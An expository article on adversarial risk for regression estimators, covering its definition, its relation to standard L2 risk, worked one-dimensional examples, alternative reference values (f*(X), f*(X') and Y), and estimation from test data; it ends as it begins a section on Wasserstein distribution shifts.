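# Adversarial risk for regression estimators: definition, relation to L2 risk, and choice of neighbourhood

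## Regression, squared-error risk and attacks on test inputs

Regression estimates how a numerical response depends on one or more inputs, such as how the price of a flat depends on its size and age. Statisticians usually measure an estimate's accuracy by its squared error, averaged over likely inputs. The adversarial risk of a regression estimator is a stricter measure that averages the worst squared error anyone could cause by moving each new input a short distance before the estimator is applied. The two measures are equal when the permitted distance is zero, and most of the theory concerns how much they differ when it is positive.

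### The model and its risk

Write X for the input, a list of d numbers, and Y for the response, a single number. Both are random. The regression function f* gives the mean response at each input, f*(x) = E(Y | X = x), and everything else in Y is noise:

Y = f*(X) + ξ, with E(ξ | X) = 0.

The noise has conditional mean zero by definition, because it is what remains after subtracting the conditional mean from Y. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, set up the model this way, then assume that the inputs have a density on the cube [0,1]^d that is bounded away from zero and infinity, and that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

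The statistician cannot observe f* directly, so they estimate it with a function f̂, the estimator, computed from a training sample of n independent pairs (X_1, Y_1), …, (X_n, Y_n). Estimators range from simple ones, such as the average price of all training flats that resemble the new flat, to more elaborate ones, such as neural networks. The estimator is random because it depends on the random sample.

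The standard L2 risk of the estimator is

R_0 = E[(f̂(X) − f*(X))²].

Here X is a new input, independent of the training sample. The expectation is over both the training sample and X.

R_0 measures how well f̂ recovers f*. Someone who wants to predict prices cares about a different quantity, the squared distance between f̂(X) and the actual response Y. The two differ by a constant. Let σ² = E[ξ²] be the variance of the noise in the new response. Since f̂(X) − Y = (f̂(X) − f*(X)) − ξ, squaring gives

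(f̂(X) − Y)² = (f̂(X) − f*(X))² − 2ξ(f̂(X) − f*(X)) + ξ².

Now hold the training sample and the new input fixed and average over the new noise alone. The difference f̂(X) − f*(X) is then just a number, and ξ has mean zero, so the middle term vanishes. Averaging over everything else leaves

E[(f̂(X) − Y)²] = R_0 + σ².

Suppose the noise has standard deviation 3. An estimator with R_0 = 1 then has prediction error 10, and one with R_0 = 0.5 has prediction error 9.5, so halving R_0 lowers the prediction error by only five per cent. Prediction error on fresh data therefore gives the same ranking of estimators as R_0, but a large relative difference in R_0 can correspond to a small one in prediction error. The derivation also requires the new noise to be independent of f̂. This condition fails on the training points, where an estimator that reproduces every training response has zero error whatever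 its R_0.

### What an average over inputs can hide

R_0 weights the squared error in each region of the input space by the probability that an input falls there. An error of 10 on a set of inputs with probability one in a million adds 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 to the risk. An error of any size on a set of probability zero adds nothing.

Peng and Yang give an extreme example. The input is a single variable, uniform on [0,1], and f* is zero everywhere. The estimator is badly wrong at roughly e^n equally spaced points and good elsewhere. In the simplest version, f̂ equals 1 at those points and 0 at all others. The points have total probability zero, so R_0 = 0, the lowest possible value. With n = 10, there are about 22,000 points, spaced about 0.000045 apart, and every input is within that distance of one. Anyone who can move the input by e^(−n) can therefore produce an error of 1 every time,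 and collecting more data does not help.

The function is artificial, but it shows that if the estimator can be this irregular, a bound on R_0 alone cannot limit the error at a perturbed input, however small the perturbation.

### Consistency, smoothness and the minimax rate

An estimator is consistent if R_0 tends to zero as the sample size n grows. This is a weak requirement because it does not specify a rate of convergence. Statisticians therefore also study how fast the risk can fall, which depends on how complicated f* may be. If f* could oscillate without limit between the training points, no estimator could offer any guarantee.

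The usual restriction is to a Hölder class, a set of functions with a given degree of smoothness β > 0. For β up to 1, the condition limits how quickly the function can change: |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖^β for all inputs x and z, where ‖x − z‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance and L is a constant. At β = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition, under which the function changes by at most L per unit of distance. Smaller values of β allow sharper changes; the square root on [0,1], which has infinite slope at zero, has β = 1/2. For β above 1 the function must have derivatives, and the condition applies to the highest of them. Write ⌊β⌋ for the largest integer strictly below β, and D^s f for a partial derivative of total order |s|. The class H(β, L) then contains every f for which

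max over |s| ≤ ⌊β⌋ of sup_x |D^s f(x)| + max over |s| = ⌊β⌋ of sup_{x≠z} |D^s f(x) − D^s f(z)| / ‖x − z‖^(β−⌊β⌋) ≤ L.

The first term bounds the function and its derivatives, and the second keeps the highest derivatives from changing too abruptly.

Given such a class, the minimax risk comes from two steps. For each estimator, find the function in the class on which its R_0 is largest. Then look for the estimator whose largest R_0 is smallest. The minimax rate is the speed at which the resulting number falls as n grows, and for Hölder classes it is

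inf over f̂ of sup over f* in H(β, L) of R_0 ≍ n^(−2β/(2β+d)),

where ≍ means that each side is at most a constant multiple of the other. *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression* (2022) credits the result to work that Stone published in 1982.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose the estimator averages the training responses within a distance h of the point of interest, and β is at most 1. The function can vary by about h^β over that window, which contributes about h^(2β) to the squared error. The window holds about nh^d training points, so averaging reduces the noise variance to about 1/(nh^d). Widening the window increases the first contribution and decreases the second. They balance at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), where both equal the minimax rate. For smoother functions, the estimator needs to fit a polynomial in the window instead of taking a plain average, but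 the balance is the same.

With one input and β = 1, the rate is n^(−2/3), so halving the risk takes about 2.8 times as much data. With ten inputs and the same smoothness, the rate is n^(−1/6), and halving the risk takes 64 times as much data. Increasing the smoothness to β = 2 while keeping ten inputs reduces that factor to about 11.

The sup-norm error is the largest error anywhere in the domain, rather than the average. Peng and Yang give its minimax rate, for the absolute error, as (n/log n)^(−β/(2β+d)), which is the square root of the L2 rate apart from a logarithmic factor. So the Hölder class does not force a large gap between average and worst-point error. The gap in the e^n example comes from the choice of estimator.

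### Norms and balls

A "small" change to an input means little until someone fixes how to measure it. Let δ = (δ_1, …, δ_d) be the change. Three measures of its size, or norms, are common:

- the ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖_1 = |δ_1| + … + |δ_d|, the total of the changes;
- the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖_2 = √(δ_1² + … + δ_d²), the straight-line distance;
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖_∞ = max |δ_j|, the largest change to any one coordinate.

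The ball B(x, r) is the set of points within distance r of x. For an input with two coordinates, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes through x, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2r. The diamond lies inside the disc and the disc inside the square, with areas 2r², πr² and 4r², so the same radius allows a larger set of changes under ℓ∞ than under ℓ1. For example, the change δ = (0.3, −0.4) has ℓ1 norm 0.7, ℓ2 norm 0.5 and ℓ∞ norm 0.4. At r = 0.5, the point x + δ is therefore outside the diamond, on the edge of the disc and inside the square. When inputs lie in [0,1]^d, authors usually keep only the part of the ball inside the cube.

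### Attacks on test inputs

A test-time attack happens after f̂ has been trained on clean data and fixed. The attacker replaces a new input X with some x' in B(X, r), so the prediction becomes f̂(x') instead of f̂(X). For example, a seller attacks a price model by overstating a flat's floor area by half a square metre. The adversarial risk R_r takes the worst x' in the ball, so it allows for an attacker who knows f̂ completely. It also covers cases with no attacker, such as a sensor whose readings are off by up to r.

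The concern about altered test inputs came from classification, where the output is a category instead of a number. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used gradients to find altered inputs that would evade a deployed classifier. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the name "adversarial examples" to images that a network misclassifies after barely perceptible changes. One of the paper's networks for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on those digits, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them.

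That comparison is a milder form of the e^n example, in a real trained network. The bad inputs lie close to the good ones but occupy so little volume that random sampling almost never finds them, though a search guided by the network's gradients finds them easily. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then showed that a model need not be deep or complicated to be vulnerable. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell threes from sevens, with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction, an ℓ∞ perturbation, the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read digits altered by that much.

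Attacks on test inputs remain a problem after a decade of work on defences. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard image network classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but none when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

An attack on a regression estimator moves a numerical prediction by some amount, which squared error measures. The regression literature therefore uses the expected worst-case squared error, whereas image classification papers report the percentage of wrong labels, because an attack on a classifier either changes the label or doesn't.

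Some papers use "adversarial robustness" for a different threat. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a deployed model, from poisoning attacks, which tamper with training. *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) studies poisoning by an adversary who replaces up to q of the n training responses. It shows that a classical smoothing spline still converges to f* as long as q is a vanishing share of n. This result does not cover attacks that change only the next input, which Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) call "future X attacks" in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*.

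## The definition of adversarial risk and its value at radius zero

An attack on a future input changes the point at which someone evaluates the estimator, but the quantity they wanted to estimate stays the same. A seller who overstates a flat's floor area doesn't change what the flat is worth. The adversarial L2 risk therefore compares the prediction at the altered input with the regression function at the original one:

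R_r = E[ sup over x' in B(X, r) of (f̂(x') − f*(X))² ].

The supremum, sup, is the largest value over the ball, or the smallest upper bound if there is no largest value. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) take B(X, r) to be an ℓp ball, for any p from 1 to ∞. Hou and colleagues use the Euclidean ball. Both balls lie within the cube [0,1]^d. Peng and Yang's 2025 paper replaces the ball with a general set A(x) of permitted inputs, which must contain x but may vary in size and shape with x.

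Suppose a trained estimator f̂ is fixed, and flats with the same characteristics as a new flat have a mean price of 300 thousand euros. Given the new flat's true floor area, f̂ predicts 310, so the squared error is 100. If the seller can misstate the area by up to half a square metre, and each square metre adds 10 to the prediction, the seller can produce any prediction from 305 to 315. The largest squared error in the ball is then (315 − 300)² = 225. Averaging this maximum over new flats and training samples gives R_r.

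### One perturbation for each input

The supremum is inside the expectation, so the attacker sees the fitted estimator and the new input before choosing a perturbation. Suppose a second flat has a mean price of 400 and a prediction of 390. Because the prediction is too low, the most damaging change is to understate the flat's area, which lowers the prediction to 385 and makes the squared error 225. If the two flats are equally likely, the average worst squared error is 225, compared with 100 without perturbation.

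Now suppose the attacker has to commit to one change for all flats. Overstating every area by half a square metre gives errors of 15 and −5, with an average square of 125. Understating every area gives the same average. The shared change harms one flat and partly corrects the error on the other. In symbols, the supremum has moved outside the expectation and runs over a single shift δ:

sup over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of E[(f̂(X + δ) − f*(X))²].

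This is never larger than the version with the supremum inside, provided both allow the same shifts. In image classification, a shared shift is called a universal perturbation. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single, barely perceptible vectors that make good classifiers mislabel most natural images. According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), the shared vector is the only technical difference from a standard adversarial perturbation. R_r covers the stronger attack, in which each input gets its own vector.

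An attacker can also fix in advance a rule T that sends every x to some T(x) in B(x, r). The squared error at T(x) never exceeds the supremum over B(x, r), so the rule's average squared error is at most R_r. The attacker can also choose T(x) so that the error at each x is as close to the supremum as they like. The supremum of the average squared error over all such rules is therefore R_r, as long as T can be chosen regular enough for its average error to exist. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) gives conditions under which the supremum and rule-based definitions agree for classifiers.

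A third description replaces the rule with a shifted distribution of inputs. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that, for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, the expected supremum equals the worst expected loss over all distributions that an attacker can reach by moving each piece of probability mass a distance of at most r. In regression, each piece must keep the f*(X) of its original location, because the reference value does not move. The limit must also apply to each piece separately. If it applied only to the average distance, an attacker could leave most inputs alone and move a few of them a long way, so the worst expected loss would be at least as large and often larger.

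### Other powers and the sup norm

Squared error is one choice among many. For any q ≥ 1, Peng and Yang define the adversarial L_q risk as

E[ sup over x' in A(X) of |f̂(x') − f*(X)|^q ].

Setting q = 2 and A(x) = B(x, r) gives R_r, and q = 1 gives the average worst absolute error. Larger values of q put more weight on the inputs where the attack does the most damage. The limiting case is the adversarial sup-norm risk,

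E[ sup over x in [0,1]^d of sup over x' in A(x) of |f̂(x') − f*(x)| ],

where the expectation is over the training sample alone, because the outer supremum has replaced the draw of a new input. For a fixed f̂, the q-th root of the L_q risk can only rise with q, and it never exceeds the sup-norm value.

The sup-norm version came first in this line of work. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, define it with one set Δ of permitted shifts for the whole domain, so that A(x) consists of the points x + δ with δ in Δ. The attacker can still choose a different δ at each x. The general A(x) of the 2025 paper also covers cases where the permitted shifts depend on x, such as a sensor whose readings are less accurate at high temperatures.

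### The midpoint and the half-range

The supremum in R_r looks awkward to compute because both the prediction and its distance from f*(X) seem to matter at every point of the ball. In fact, only the highest and lowest predictions matter. Write u for the supremum of f̂ on B(x, r) and l for its infimum, the largest lower bound, and assume both are finite. Let c = f*(x). Every prediction in the ball lies between l and u, so the greatest distance from c is at one end or the other:

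sup over x' in B(x, r) of |f̂(x') − c| = max(u − c, c − l).

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the absolute value of their difference. Here the sum is u − l and the difference is u + l − 2c, so

max(u − c, c − l) = |c − (u + l)/2| + (u − l)/2.

Call m_r(x) = (u + l)/2 the midpoint and v_r(x) = (u − l)/2 the half-range. The largest squared error is the square of the largest absolute error, and averaging gives the exact formula

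R_r = E[ (|f*(X) − m_r(X)| + v_r(X))² ].

Peng and Yang use this decomposition in their proofs, with the power q in place of the square. For the flat with mean price 300, the midpoint is 310 and the half-range is 5, so the worst error is 10 + 5 = 15, as before. The midpoint can differ from the original prediction. If the prediction at the true area were still 310 but the predictions in the ball ran from 306 to 320, the midpoint would be 313, the half-range 7 and the worst error 20.

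In this formula, m_r takes the place of f̂ in the standard risk, and v_r measures how much the estimator varies within the ball. The midpoint error and the half-range are added before squaring, so an estimator with a midpoint error of 3 and a half-range of 4 at some input has a worst squared error of (3 + 4)² = 49 there, not 9 + 16 = 25.

By the formula, the worst input is where the prediction is highest if f*(X) lies below the midpoint, and where it is lowest if f*(X) lies above. An attacker who knows f̂ therefore only needs to know which side of the midpoint f*(X) is on. They don't need the response Y, although other definitions allow them to see it. Peng and Yang suggest that an attacker who doesn't know f* could estimate it from their own data. If the attacker can't do that, Peng and Yang interpret the risk as a measure of robustness, a limit on the harm an attack could do.

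The average is not always defined in the usual theory because, as Pydi and Jog point out, the supremum of an irregular function over a ball can fail to be Borel measurable. This problem does not arise for continuous estimators, and in Euclidean space it can be solved by using the larger family of Lebesgue measurable sets. The highest prediction on B(x, r) exceeds a number t exactly when x lies within r of the region where f̂ exceeds t, and Pydi and Jog prove that widening a region in this way keeps it Lebesgue measurable. The same argument works for the lowest prediction, so m_r and v_r are Lebesgue measurable too.

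### Radius zero and larger radii

At r = 0 the ball contains only X. The highest and lowest predictions are both f̂(X), so m_0(X) = f̂(X) and v_0(X) = 0, and the formula becomes

E[ (|f*(X) − f̂(X)| + 0)² ] = R_0,

the standard L2 risk. A ball of radius zero is the same single point in every norm, so the choice of norm has no effect here. The argument also works for any other description of the attack. Whenever A(x) = {x}, the adversarial L_q risk becomes E|f̂(X) − f*(X)|^q, and the adversarial sup-norm risk becomes the ordinary one. The equality needs no smoothness from f̂ or f*, but it concerns r = 0 alone: for the estimator with spikes at e^n points, R_r is already 1 at a tiny positive radius.

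R_r never decreases as r grows. If r ≤ s, then B(x, r) lies inside B(x, s), and a supremum over a larger set is at least as large. This holds at every input and for every training sample, so it still holds after averaging. Taking the smaller radius to be zero gives R_r ≥ R_0. The same reasoning applies to any two attacks where one allows every perturbation the other allows. Peng and Yang use this in a lower-bound proof whose direct argument works only for r below 1/8. For larger attacks, they take a smaller attack of radius 1/16 contained in the larger one, and its lower bound also applies to the larger attack.

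The comparison with R_0 depends on A(x) containing x, meaning the attacker may leave the input unchanged. Suppose f*(x) = x and f̂(x) = x − 0.1, and a faulty instrument always adds exactly 0.1 to the input. Away from the edge of the domain, the fault cancels the estimator's error, and the risk under this forced change is lower than R_0.

R_r can also stay constant as r increases. If f̂ is constant over the ball around almost every input, then v_r = 0, m_r = f̂ and R_r = R_0. Once the ball covers the whole cube, at r = √d for Euclidean balls, increasing r further gives the attacker no new inputs to choose from.

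### The true function has positive adversarial risk

Under standard L2 risk the best possible estimate is f* itself, with R_0 = 0. Its adversarial risk is

E[ sup over x' in B(X, r) of (f*(x') − f*(X))² ],

which is positive whenever f* varies within the ball around a set of inputs of positive probability. For a continuous f* on the cube and r > 0, the only exceptions are constant functions. If f* changes by at most L per unit of distance, the risk is at most L²r². No amount of training data reduces this number, because it involves no estimation.

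Since f* no longer has zero adversarial risk, another function might have lower risk. Peng and Yang identified the best function for the sup-norm version in 2024. An estimate gives a single number at each point x', but the attacker may have started from any x that can reach x', and f*(x) may differ among those starting points. The worst error at x' is smallest when the estimate is halfway between the highest and lowest of these values. The best function under attack is therefore the midpoint of f* over the neighbourhood, and its worst error is half the largest difference between values of f* within any one neighbourhood.

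A step function shows the difference. Let X be uniform on [0,1], let f* be 0 below 1/2 and 1 from 1/2 upwards, and let r be less than 1/4. An attacker can push any input within r of the step across it and cause an error of 1. Such inputs have probability 2r, so the adversarial L2 risk of f* is 2r. The midpoint function equals 1/2 within r of the step and agrees with f* elsewhere. An attacker can now cause an error only on inputs within 2r of the step, which have probability 4r, and the error is at most 1/2. The adversarial L2 risk is therefore 4r × 1/4 = r, half that of f*, and the worst error under attack, measured in the sup norm, falls from 1 to 1/2. But the standard L2 risk rises from 0 to 2r × 1/4 = r/2.

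In classification, adversarial risk can also have a positive minimum. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, define adversarial risk as the probability that some point in the ball around X receives the wrong label, which at r = 0 is the ordinary error rate. They then subtract the lowest error rate achievable without an attack. In the worst case over their class of distributions, the difference is positive even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution. Pydi and Jog note that adversarial risk can be zero only if the two classes are at least 2r apart. R_r is likewise measured relative to perfect recovery of f* without an attack, so a positive value can reflect the variation of f* as well as poor estimation.

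### A worked example in one dimension

Let X be uniform on [0,1] and let f*(x) = x. Consider the estimates

f̂(x) = 1/2 + a(x − 1/2), with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

The estimate is f* when a = 1 and always 1/2, the overall mean, when a = 0. Values of a in between pull the predictions towards the mean. The functions are fixed in advance, so we average only over X.

Let T = |X − 1/2| be the distance of the input from the centre. Without an attack, the prediction is too close to 1/2 by (1 − a)T. The most damaging move is to shift the input by r towards the centre, and past it if necessary, which pushes the prediction a further ar in the same direction. For r up to 1/2 there is always room for this move inside [0,1], so the edges of the domain cause no trouble. The worst absolute error is

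(1 − a)T + ar.

T is uniform on [0, 1/2], so its mean is 1/4 and the mean of T² is 1/12. Squaring the worst error and averaging gives

R_r = (1 − a)²/12 + a(1 − a)r/2 + a²r².

The first term is R_0. Away from the edges, the last term is the squared half-range. The middle term appears because the two errors add before being squared.

| Slope a | R_r at r = 0 | R_r at r = 0.2 | R_r at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
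| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.0208 | 0.0558 | 0.0808 |
| 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The true function has the lowest risk at r = 0 and r = 0.2. At r = 0.3 it has the highest risk, and the estimate with half the correct slope has the lowest. The flat estimate has risk 1/12 at every radius, because an attacker cannot change its value by moving the input.

Lowering the slope slightly from 1 to 1 − ε changes the worst error at an input from r to r + ε(T − r). The error increases for inputs further than r from the centre and decreases for inputs closer than r. The average of T is 1/4, so the ranking starts to change at r = 1/4. A slightly flatter estimate raises R_r when r is smaller than this and lowers it when r is larger. Minimising the formula over slopes between 0 and 1 gives a = 1 up to r = 1/4, then a = (1 − 3r)/(1 − 6r + 12r²), which reaches zero at r = 1/3. At r = 0.3 the best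 slope is about 0.36, with a risk of 0.0804. Beyond r = 1/3, the estimate with the lowest risk in this family is the constant one, which ignores the input.

The ranking also depends on the power q. The average worst absolute error is (1 − a)/4 + ar, and the largest worst error anywhere in the domain is (1 − a)/2 + ar. At r = 0.3, each of the three measures favours a different estimate:

| Slope a | Adversarial L1 risk | Adversarial L2 risk | Adversarial sup-norm risk |
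|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.0808 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.5 |

Flattening the estimate reduces the worst error near the centre but increases it near 0 and 1. The sup-norm risk depends only on the two ends of the interval, where flattening adds the most error, so it is lowest for the true function for every r below 1/2. The L1 risk weights each error in proportion to its size, and at this radius the reductions near the centre outweigh the increases at the ends. Squaring gives the large errors at the ends more weight, so the L2 risk is lower for a partly flattened estimate than for a completely flat one.

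## Measuring the error against f*(X), f*(X') or Y

R_r uses f*(X) as the reference value because misreporting a flat's area doesn't change the flat. If the flat really does change, the value to aim for changes with it, and the localized sup-norm risk compares each prediction with the mean response at the new input:

S_r = E[ sup over x' in B(X, r) of (f̂(x') − f*(x'))² ].

The output-aware risk uses the observed response instead of a mean:

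P_r = E[ sup over x' in B(X, r) of (f̂(x') − Y)² ].

Peng and Yang call the version of S_r at a fixed input x the "localized sup-norm risk" and use it to construct estimators, not to measure an attack. P_r is the regression counterpart of the usual measure for image classifiers, where the tester knows the correct label. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) defines both R_r and P_r and works mainly with R_r.

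### A misreported area and a real extension

In the flat example, the mean price is 300 thousand euros and the model predicts 310 thousand. Each extra square metre adds 10 thousand to the prediction but only 8 thousand to the true mean price.

As before, a seller who overstates the area by half a square metre raises the prediction to 315, for a squared error of 225. Suppose instead that the owner moves a wall and actually gains half a square metre. The prediction is again 315, but the mean price of such flats is 304, so the error is 11. Losing half a square metre would give a prediction of 305 against a mean of 296, an error of 9. The worst squared error from a real change is 121.

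The choice between R_r and S_r depends on why the input changed. R_r suits measurement error, rounding and tampering, and S_r suits real changes in the object measured. The model's output does not indicate which applies, because the model receives the same altered input in both cases.

P_r also treats the input as misreported, but it includes the noise in the response. If the original flat sells for 297, the worst error is 315 − 297 = 18.

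When f̂ = f*, S_r is zero at every radius, because the prediction and the reference value are both evaluated at X', but R_r is usually positive. At r = 0, S_r equals R_0, and P_r equals the ordinary prediction error, R_0 + σ².

The three risks can rank estimates differently. Return to the example with X uniform on [0,1], f*(x) = x and f̂(x) = 1/2 + a(x − 1/2). Here f̂(x') − f*(x') = (1 − a)(1/2 − x'), which is largest in size when x' is as far from the centre as the ball and the domain allow. With T = |X − 1/2|, this gives

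S_r = (1 − a)² E[min(T + r, 1/2)²].

For P_r, let the noise be +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, so that σ² = 0.04. At r = 0.3 the values are:

| Slope a | R_r | S_r | P_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.2140 |
| 0.5 | 0.0808 | 0.0538 | 0.1425 |
| 0 | 0.0833 | 0.2153 | 0.1233 |

Of these three estimates, the true function has the lowest S_r, the half-slope estimate the lowest R_r and the constant estimate the lowest P_r. The constant does well under P_r because even an attacker who knows Y cannot move its prediction. It does badly under S_r because its prediction stays the same when the true value changes.

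### An adversary who cannot see Y

Although R_r doesn't involve Y, it has an exact interpretation as a prediction error. Suppose an adversary knows f̂, f* and the new input X, and has to choose x' before the response is known. Hold the training sample and X fixed. The choice of x' cannot depend on the new noise, so the cross term −2ξ(f̂(x') − f*(X)) averages to zero, just as it did in the derivation for R_0. This leaves

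E[(f̂(x') − Y)² | X] = (f̂(x') − f*(X))² + E[ξ² | X].

The last term doesn't involve x', so the adversary maximises the expected prediction error by maximising (f̂(x') − f*(X))². Taking the supremum and averaging over inputs and training samples gives

E[ sup over x' in B(X, r) of E[(f̂(x') − Y)² | X] ] = R_r + σ².

Peng and Yang give this identity in an appendix to their 2025 paper. It holds even if the noise variance depends on X, in which case σ² is the average variance. Since σ² is the lowest prediction error any function of X can achieve without an attack, R_r is the amount by which the attacked estimator's prediction error exceeds that minimum.

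Peng and Yang argue that neither side usually knows the future response. For example, a seller can misstate a flat's area but doesn't know exactly what it will sell for. P_r is more appropriate when the response already exists and the attacker has seen it, or when a tester wants a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows.

An adversary would need to know f* throughout the ball to find the worst point for S_r, because the reference value f*(x') changes with x'. Knowing only which side of the midpoint f*(X) is on would not be enough.

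### The value of knowing Y

An adversary who sees Y can choose x' according to the noise, so the cross term no longer averages to zero. The midpoint formula still applies, with Y as the reference value:

P_r = E[ (|Y − m_r(X)| + v_r(X))² ].

Write D = f*(X) − m_r(X) for the midpoint error, so that Y − m_r(X) = D + ξ. Expanding the squares in the two risks gives

P_r = E[(D + ξ)²] + 2E[|D + ξ| v_r(X)] + E[v_r(X)²],

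R_r = E[D²] + 2E[|D| v_r(X)] + E[v_r(X)²].

The noise has mean zero given X and the training sample, so E[(D + ξ)²] = E[D²] + σ². Subtracting leaves

P_r − R_r = σ² + 2E[ v_r(X)(|D + ξ| − |D|) ].

The last expectation cannot be negative. With X and the training sample fixed, the average of |D + ξ| is at least the absolute value of the average of D + ξ, which is |D|. For an upper bound, |D + ξ| − |D| is at most |ξ|. If the noise is also independent of X, the expectation of v_r(X)|ξ| splits into a product, so

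σ² ≤ P_r − R_r ≤ σ² + 2E|ξ|·E[v_r(X)].

The worst prediction error is P_r when the adversary sees Y and R_r + σ² when they don't. Seeing Y therefore lets the adversary increase the worst error by P_r − R_r − σ².

For the flat, the midpoint is 310, the half-range is 5 and the mean price is 300. Suppose the sale price is 330 or 270 with equal probability. An attacker who doesn't know which does best by raising the prediction to 315. The errors are then 15 and 45, and their average square is 1125, the sum of the squared error against the mean price (225) and the variance of the price (900). An attacker who knows the price still raises the prediction to 315 if the flat will sell for 270, but lowers it to 305 if it will sell for 330, which increases that error from 15 to 25. The average square rises by 200 to 1325. The upper bound on this increase is 2 × 30 × 5 = 300.

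If prices varied by only 3 either way, they would always fall below the midpoint, and the attacker would raise the prediction whether or not they knew the price. Knowing the price helps the attacker only when the noise can move Y across the midpoint.

For an accurate estimator and a small radius, this value can be much larger than R_r. Suppose f̂ = f* has slope 1, the noise is standard normal and r = 0.1. Away from the edges of the domain, R_r is then 0.01, while the value of knowing Y is 2 × 0.798 × 0.1, or about 0.16. As r shrinks, the value of knowing Y falls in proportion to r and R_r in proportion to r². Subtracting σ² from P_r therefore gives a poor estimate of R_r here.

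The two risks still agree about convergence. Since E[v_r(X)] is at most √R_r and E|ξ| is at most σ, the upper bound implies

P_r ≤ (√R_r + σ)².

Therefore, if R_r tends to zero, P_r tends to σ². Peng and Yang state a looser bound that covers other powers of the error. Under this bound, the output-aware risk is at most a constant times the sum of the adversarial L_q risk and E|ξ|^q. For absolute error, the constant is 1.

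### Estimation from test data

P_r is the easier of the two to estimate because test data contain the responses. The estimate is the average of (|Y_i − m_r(X_i)| + v_r(X_i))² over the test pairs (X_i, Y_i), where m_r(X_i) is the midpoint between the highest and lowest predictions in the ball around X_i and v_r(X_i) is half their difference. If the test pairs are independent of the training sample, this estimate is unbiased for the fitted f̂. The definition of P_r also averages over training samples, which would require refitting the estimator on new samples.

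*Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses adversarial training, fitting neural networks by minimising the same kind of average over the training pairs. The minimised average is not a reliable estimate of P_r, because the fitted network depends on those pairs.

Computing R_r requires f*(X_i), which researchers know in simulations but not in real data. They can replace f* with another estimate g, fitted to separate data. At each input, this changes the worst absolute error by at most |g(X) − f*(X)|. The square root of the resulting risk therefore differs from √R_r by at most the square root of g's L2 risk. Replacing f* with f̂ can be badly misleading because the result measures only how much the predictions vary, so any constant estimate gets a risk of zero however wrong it is.

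For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, R_r depends on the true distribution only through the true coefficients and the covariance matrix of the inputs. Xing and colleagues substitute estimates for both, such as least-squares coefficients and the sample covariance.

Another option is to keep the real responses but hide them from the attacker. The attacker uses g only to guess whether f*(X_i) is above or below the midpoint and chooses the worst x' for that guess. The error is then measured against Y_i and squared. By Peng and Yang's identity, the expected squared error is at most R_r + σ². A wrong guess lowers the squared error at that input by 4|D|v_r(X), and it can happen only if g(X) is at least |D| away from f*(X). The expected squared error is therefore below R_r + σ² by at most 4E[|g(X) − f*(X)| v_r(X)], which is small if g is accurate or the predictions barely vary within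 the ball.

Recovering R_r also requires an estimate of σ². If some inputs have two independent responses and the noise variance is constant, half the average squared difference between the paired responses is an unbiased estimate.

Someone who knows only P_r and σ² can still bracket R_r when the noise is independent of X:

(√P_r − σ)² ≤ R_r ≤ P_r − σ².

For the flat with P_r = 1325 and σ = 30, the limits are about 41 and 425. The actual value of 225 lies between them, but they are far apart.

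All of these estimates assume that the tester can find the highest and lowest predictions. That is easy for a linear estimator, but for a neural network testers usually search with gradients. Every x' they try gives a lower bound on the supremum at that input. If the search misses the worst point, the estimated risk is too low. For example, suppose the input is one-dimensional, r = 0.1 and f̂ is badly wrong only on an interval of width one millionth. A search that tries 1,000 random points in the ball has about a 0.5% chance of hitting that interval.

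An estimator can therefore look robust because the search fails to find the worst perturbation. Hou and colleagues note that stronger attacks often break defences that were tested only against particular attacks, which is why researchers also look for certified bounds. In a simple case, if the prediction can change by at most K per unit of distance, the worst absolute error at a test pair is at most |f̂(X_i) − Y_i| + Kr. If the unperturbed absolute error is 2, K = 10 and r = 0.1, the worst squared error is at most 9. If a search finds an absolute error of 2.4, the worst squared error lies between 5.76 and 9.

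### Attacks on the whole distribution

An attack can also be described as a shift in the distribution of the data. The shift is usually bounded in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another, under the plan that minimises the distance. The order-k distance is the k-th root of the average k-th power of the distance moved. The order-∞ distance is the greatest distance any mass moves, apart from a set of probability zero. A Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every distribution within distance r of the original.

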